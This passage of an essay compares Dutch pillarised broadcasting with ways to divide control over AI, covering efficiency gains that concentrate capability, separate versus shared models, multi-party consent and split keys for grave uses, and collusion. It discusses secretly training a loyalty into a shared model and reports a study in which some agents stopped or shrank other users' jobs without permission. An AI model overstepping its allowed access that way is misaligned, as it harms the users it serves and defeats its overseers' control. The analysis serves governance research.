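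An AI regulator could not approve every answer beforehand, so cutting line by line, as the Control Commission did, would be impractical. But if it could change a model's instructions or training, it would affect all the model's answers at once. Users might never know what was missing, whereas listeners noticed VARA's day of silence in January 1934.

### Equal shares that do not stay equal

Suppose five associations each hold 20% of a country's AI computing, and one of them finds a way to get four times as much out of every chip. It now has as much effective capability as the other four combined, which is half the total, without any extra hardware.

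More generally, an association with a share *s* of the hardware that is *k* times as efficient as all the others has this share of effective capability:

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If five associations hold equal shares, one that is twice as efficient as the others has 33% of the total capability, and one that is ten times as efficient has 71%.

The lead can then compound. Suppose the country's hardware doubles twice, and each association earns its money by selling AI services, so it can buy new hardware in proportion to its capability. The efficient association gets half of the new hardware in the first doubling and more than half in the second.

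| Stage | Its share of the hardware | Its share of effective capability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 20% | 20% |
| It becomes four times as efficient | 20% | 50% |
| The hardware doubles | 35% | 68% |
| The hardware doubles again | 52% | 81% |

This example is simplified, because rivals might copy the improvement within months and income may not follow capability so closely. But radio had nothing comparable, since VARA could have made much better programmes and doubled its audience without gaining any airtime from AVRO.

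If the law divided all new hardware equally, the efficient association would stay at half of the total capability instead of climbing to four-fifths. Bringing it back to a fifth would require cutting its hardware from 20% to about 6%, which seems a perverse response to an improvement that everyone could use. Making the association share the improvement would be better, because it would put all five back at 20% of capability. But somebody would first have to discover the improvement, and an association planning to seize power would be the least likely to report it.

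### A model for each association

The most literal copy of Dutch broadcasting would give each association its own model, trained on its own material and following its own rules. Asked about wages, a Catholic model could start from Catholic teaching, and a socialist model could give quite a different answer. This would be external pluralism. If the government or one association misused its AI, the others would have the means to respond.

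Digital Watch's *Dutch publishers support ethical training of AI model* describes GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that the research institute TNO is developing on legally obtained data. More than 30 publishers and the news agency ANP are contributing archived articles, which should double the amount of high-quality training data. If so many organisations have to pool their archives for one model, it would be hard to find enough data for five separate ones. Each association would also have only a fifth of the computing power, so each model would probably be weaker than one the associations trained together.

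Giving each association its own model also would not change who controls the association. The KRO's supporters had no vote on its board, but the board needed their money and its staff's work. A board with an obedient AI might need neither. Dividing AI among five such boards would be safer than leaving it with one, but each would still be a small group that hardly depended on anyone else.

### One model with separate instructions

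Training one model and letting each association write its own instructions would be cheaper, much as the associations made their own programmes for shared transmitters. AI companies already sell their models roughly this way. According to Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced perspectives on controversial subjects by default, but a business building a service on Claude can turn this off, for example to provide openly one-sided material for debating practice. An association that wanted a socialist or evangelical assistant would need a broader version of that exception.

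*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model "steerable" if it can take on a particular perspective on request. It also describes models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, which resembles open diversity in broadcasting, and models whose answers match how opinion is distributed in a population, which resembles reflective diversity. All three ideals concern what a model tells people, so a model could meet any of them even if one person controlled it.

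If the associations share one model, the safeguard is weakest against whoever trains it. Nozema, which ran the Dutch transmitters, only broadcast programmes that others had made and could not change what AVRO's announcers said. But the developer of a shared model influences every answer, however carefully the associations write their instructions. Anyone who secretly trained a loyalty into the model would affect all five associations.

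The public could help to write the common rules, and Anthropic has tried this. For its Collective Constitutional AI exercise, it recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose rules for Claude's constitution and vote on them. Cohen and Suzor discuss this and similar experiments, and doubt that company-run programmes spread decision-making power. The company can choose the questions and decide whether the recommendations are feasible. The participants may also leave out people the model will affect, especially as a general-purpose model acquires new uses.

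They argue that people must also be able to organise, so that they can challenge decisions together. The Dutch associations had an advantage here over any panel of citizens. Participants in an exercise go home when it ends, and if the company drops one of their rules a year later, they have no shared office or budget with which to object. VARA had an office, a budget and a large membership, which made it much harder to remove than the freethinkers.

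### What separate agents cost

Giving everyone their own AI also reduces efficiency. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this loss in four simulated settings using AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as booking an appointment. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users; in another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The users' requests competed for something scarce, but sensible compromises were possible. The study covered 77 scenarios and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement.

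The table gives the results in three of the settings. In each pair, the first figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the second is for its Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting | What the researchers measured | One agent for everyone | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight computing budget | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
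| Programmers sharing the machines that test their changes before a deadline | Value of the changes that made it into the release, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patients who got an appointment in time, with a new one for whoever made way | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled that request about twice as often as the separate agents.

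The computing budget is the closest parallel to dividing control over AI. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but the budget was 100 million. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When agents could not exchange messages, Opus 5's teams reached only 7% of the best possible result and Sonnet 5's reached 2%.

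Agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also took computing power from other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that cared only about the total score had some reason to interfere.

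This could not have happened under the airtime decree, which gave each association its own hours and no way to switch off the others. The researchers tested a common pool. Fixed shares would have prevented the takeovers, but some of the budget would probably have gone to unimportant jobs while urgent ones waited.

Central direction improved the results a good deal. In the computing setting, adding an agent to lead the others helped teams of every size. When the researchers told this agent to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. This is a mixed result for a system meant to prevent capture, because a leading agent, like the NPO in Dutch broadcasting, creates a new place from which to take control.

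Shared rules sometimes worked as well. In the software setting, teams with a leader and an agreed order of priority reached 97%, and Opus 5's agents did about as well without the leader once they knew the order. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' results to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's. An order of priority that everyone knows in advance is much closer to the airtime decree than to a director. It is also harder to capture because nobody has to run it from day to day.

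The study measures the drawback of separate agents but not their benefit, since the single agent was always trying to serve everyone. A rough calculation can compare the two if we assume that a captured single agent would be worth nothing to the users and that nobody could capture the separate agents. With Opus 5's results in the software setting, separate agents would then be the better choice if the chance of capture was above 1 − 81/92, or about 12%. In the computing setting, the threshold would be 1 − 30/64, or about 53%. Good common rules would lower both thresholds, perhaps to zero, unless the same rules also improved the single agent.

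### Consent for the gravest uses

A shared model would keep most of the efficiency of a single agent if the associations had to agree only on its most serious uses. People could translate a letter or plan a bus timetable without permission, but several associations would have to consent before anyone could retrain the model, change its highest rules, connect it to weapons or let the police use it to monitor the political opposition.

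The airtime decree gave the associations nothing like this. VARA could decide how to use its own hours but had no say over how the state used its power over radio. In 1934 AVRO and the NCRV could refuse to fill VARA's hours, but they could not lift the ban on VARA.

With five associations, the protection depends on how many must agree.

| Rule | Associations a plotter must win over | Associations that can block a decision |
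|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the five Dutch broadcasters had voted in this way on whether to censor a VARA programme in the 1930s. Under a rule of three out of five, the KRO and the NCRV, whose communities dominated the Control Commission, would have needed one ally, and might well have found it in AVRO, which was angry at VARA. Under a rule of four, they would have needed the liberal Protestant VPRO as well. VARA could have blocked the censorship alone only under a rule of unanimity, but that rule would also have let any association block a decision that all the others thought necessary.

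Stopping a model should probably require fewer votes than starting it. If four associations must agree to connect it to weapons, two might be enough to disconnect it, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken attack. A lower threshold for stopping would not suit every use, because stopping a model that runs hospital equipment could kill people.

It also matters what happens when the associations cannot agree. In Italy, the opposition can block the appointment of RAI's president, but RAI has carried on without one. A veto over AI would need the opposite default, with dangerous uses blocked unless enough associations vote to allow them.

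A written promise to ask for consent would offer little protection during a coup. The associations would need to hold something that the plotters could not do without. For example, they could encrypt the model and use a well-known cryptographic technique to split the key into five parts, any four of which would unlock it. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever has that computer may be able to copy the decrypted model. Splitting the key therefore works best for a model that is not yet in use.

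Anthropic's approach could help with the rest, because a model that refuses to take part in a coup is useful against people who already have access to it. Requiring consent for retraining would make it harder for the company's own managers to remove that refusal.

### Who would choose the associations?

In 1930 a minister decided which associations got airtime, and new ones could not get in until 1965. A list of associations for AI would raise the same problem. A membership threshold would let groups qualify by proving their support, although AI makes it easier to invent members. Dutch law once dealt with a simpler version of this problem by requiring every member of a broadcasting association to hold a radio or television licence, and an AI association would need a similar identity check.

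The best reply may be that associations with a veto do not have to represent everyone. Their task is to block abuses of power, so whether one person could ever control four of them matters more than whether every community has one. A trade union federation, a council of churches, an association of judges, a consumer group and a league of municipalities have different members, funding and interests, so it would be hard to bring most of them under one leader.

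This reply works only for the most serious uses. Groups without an association would still have little say over how the model treats them in ordinary life. To gain that say, they would need either the right to organise that Cohen and Suzor describe or a route into the system like the one TROS and the EO used.

### Hardware and foreign companies

Whoever holds the machines may be able to ignore the associations, as the Germans could in 1940. The obvious precaution is to spread the hardware over several sites with different owners, so that no single site can run the whole model. An invader or a government with a loyal army could still seize every site, as the Germans seized the associations' studios and savings, but it would have to do so openly and might need several parts of the key. This would give warning and delay a determined army but not stop it, and there doesn't seem to be a better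 safeguard.

Dutch law also has limited reach over foreign companies. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are all American, and the Netherlands could not even keep out a television station in Luxembourg. IO+'s *Dutch media call for policy to safeguard information landscape* reports on a letter in which Dutch media directors ask for European legislation and a Dutch digital ecosystem. The directors write that one in nine children now relies exclusively on generative AI for information. Requirements for pluralism may also strengthen the largest companies, Verhulst warns, because they can most easily afford to comply.

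But a country can control the models its own state uses without controlling every model its citizens use. A coup in the Netherlands would probably need AI inside the army, the police or the ministries, and parliament can decide what these bodies may buy and on what terms. It could require them to use a model for which several associations hold the key. GPT-NL or a successor might be suitable, though ministers would be tempted to make exceptions if a foreign model was much better. Such a law would not protect the Netherlands from a foreign company or government that used its own AI against the country.

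### Collusion

The associations might also collude. Critics of Dutch politics worried about a cartel of leaders, and four boards working together could use a shared model against the fifth association or against everyone outside the system. Choosing associations with conflicting interests, publishing their votes and letting members dismiss their leaders would all make this less likely. Four boards are also harder to draw into a plot than one, because more people would know about it and any of them might reveal it.

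AI agents can fail together without colluding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent received a number. When all nine received the same number, groups running on a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average, and groups running on Gemini completed 5.50. When each agent received a different number, both averaged 7.25. Agents running on a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

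Copies of one model thus seem to make similar choices when given the same information, at least in this task. If five associations asked their shared model whether to approve a dangerous request, they would probably all get nearly the same answer. Their board members would have to decide for themselves, or at least consult models from different developers.
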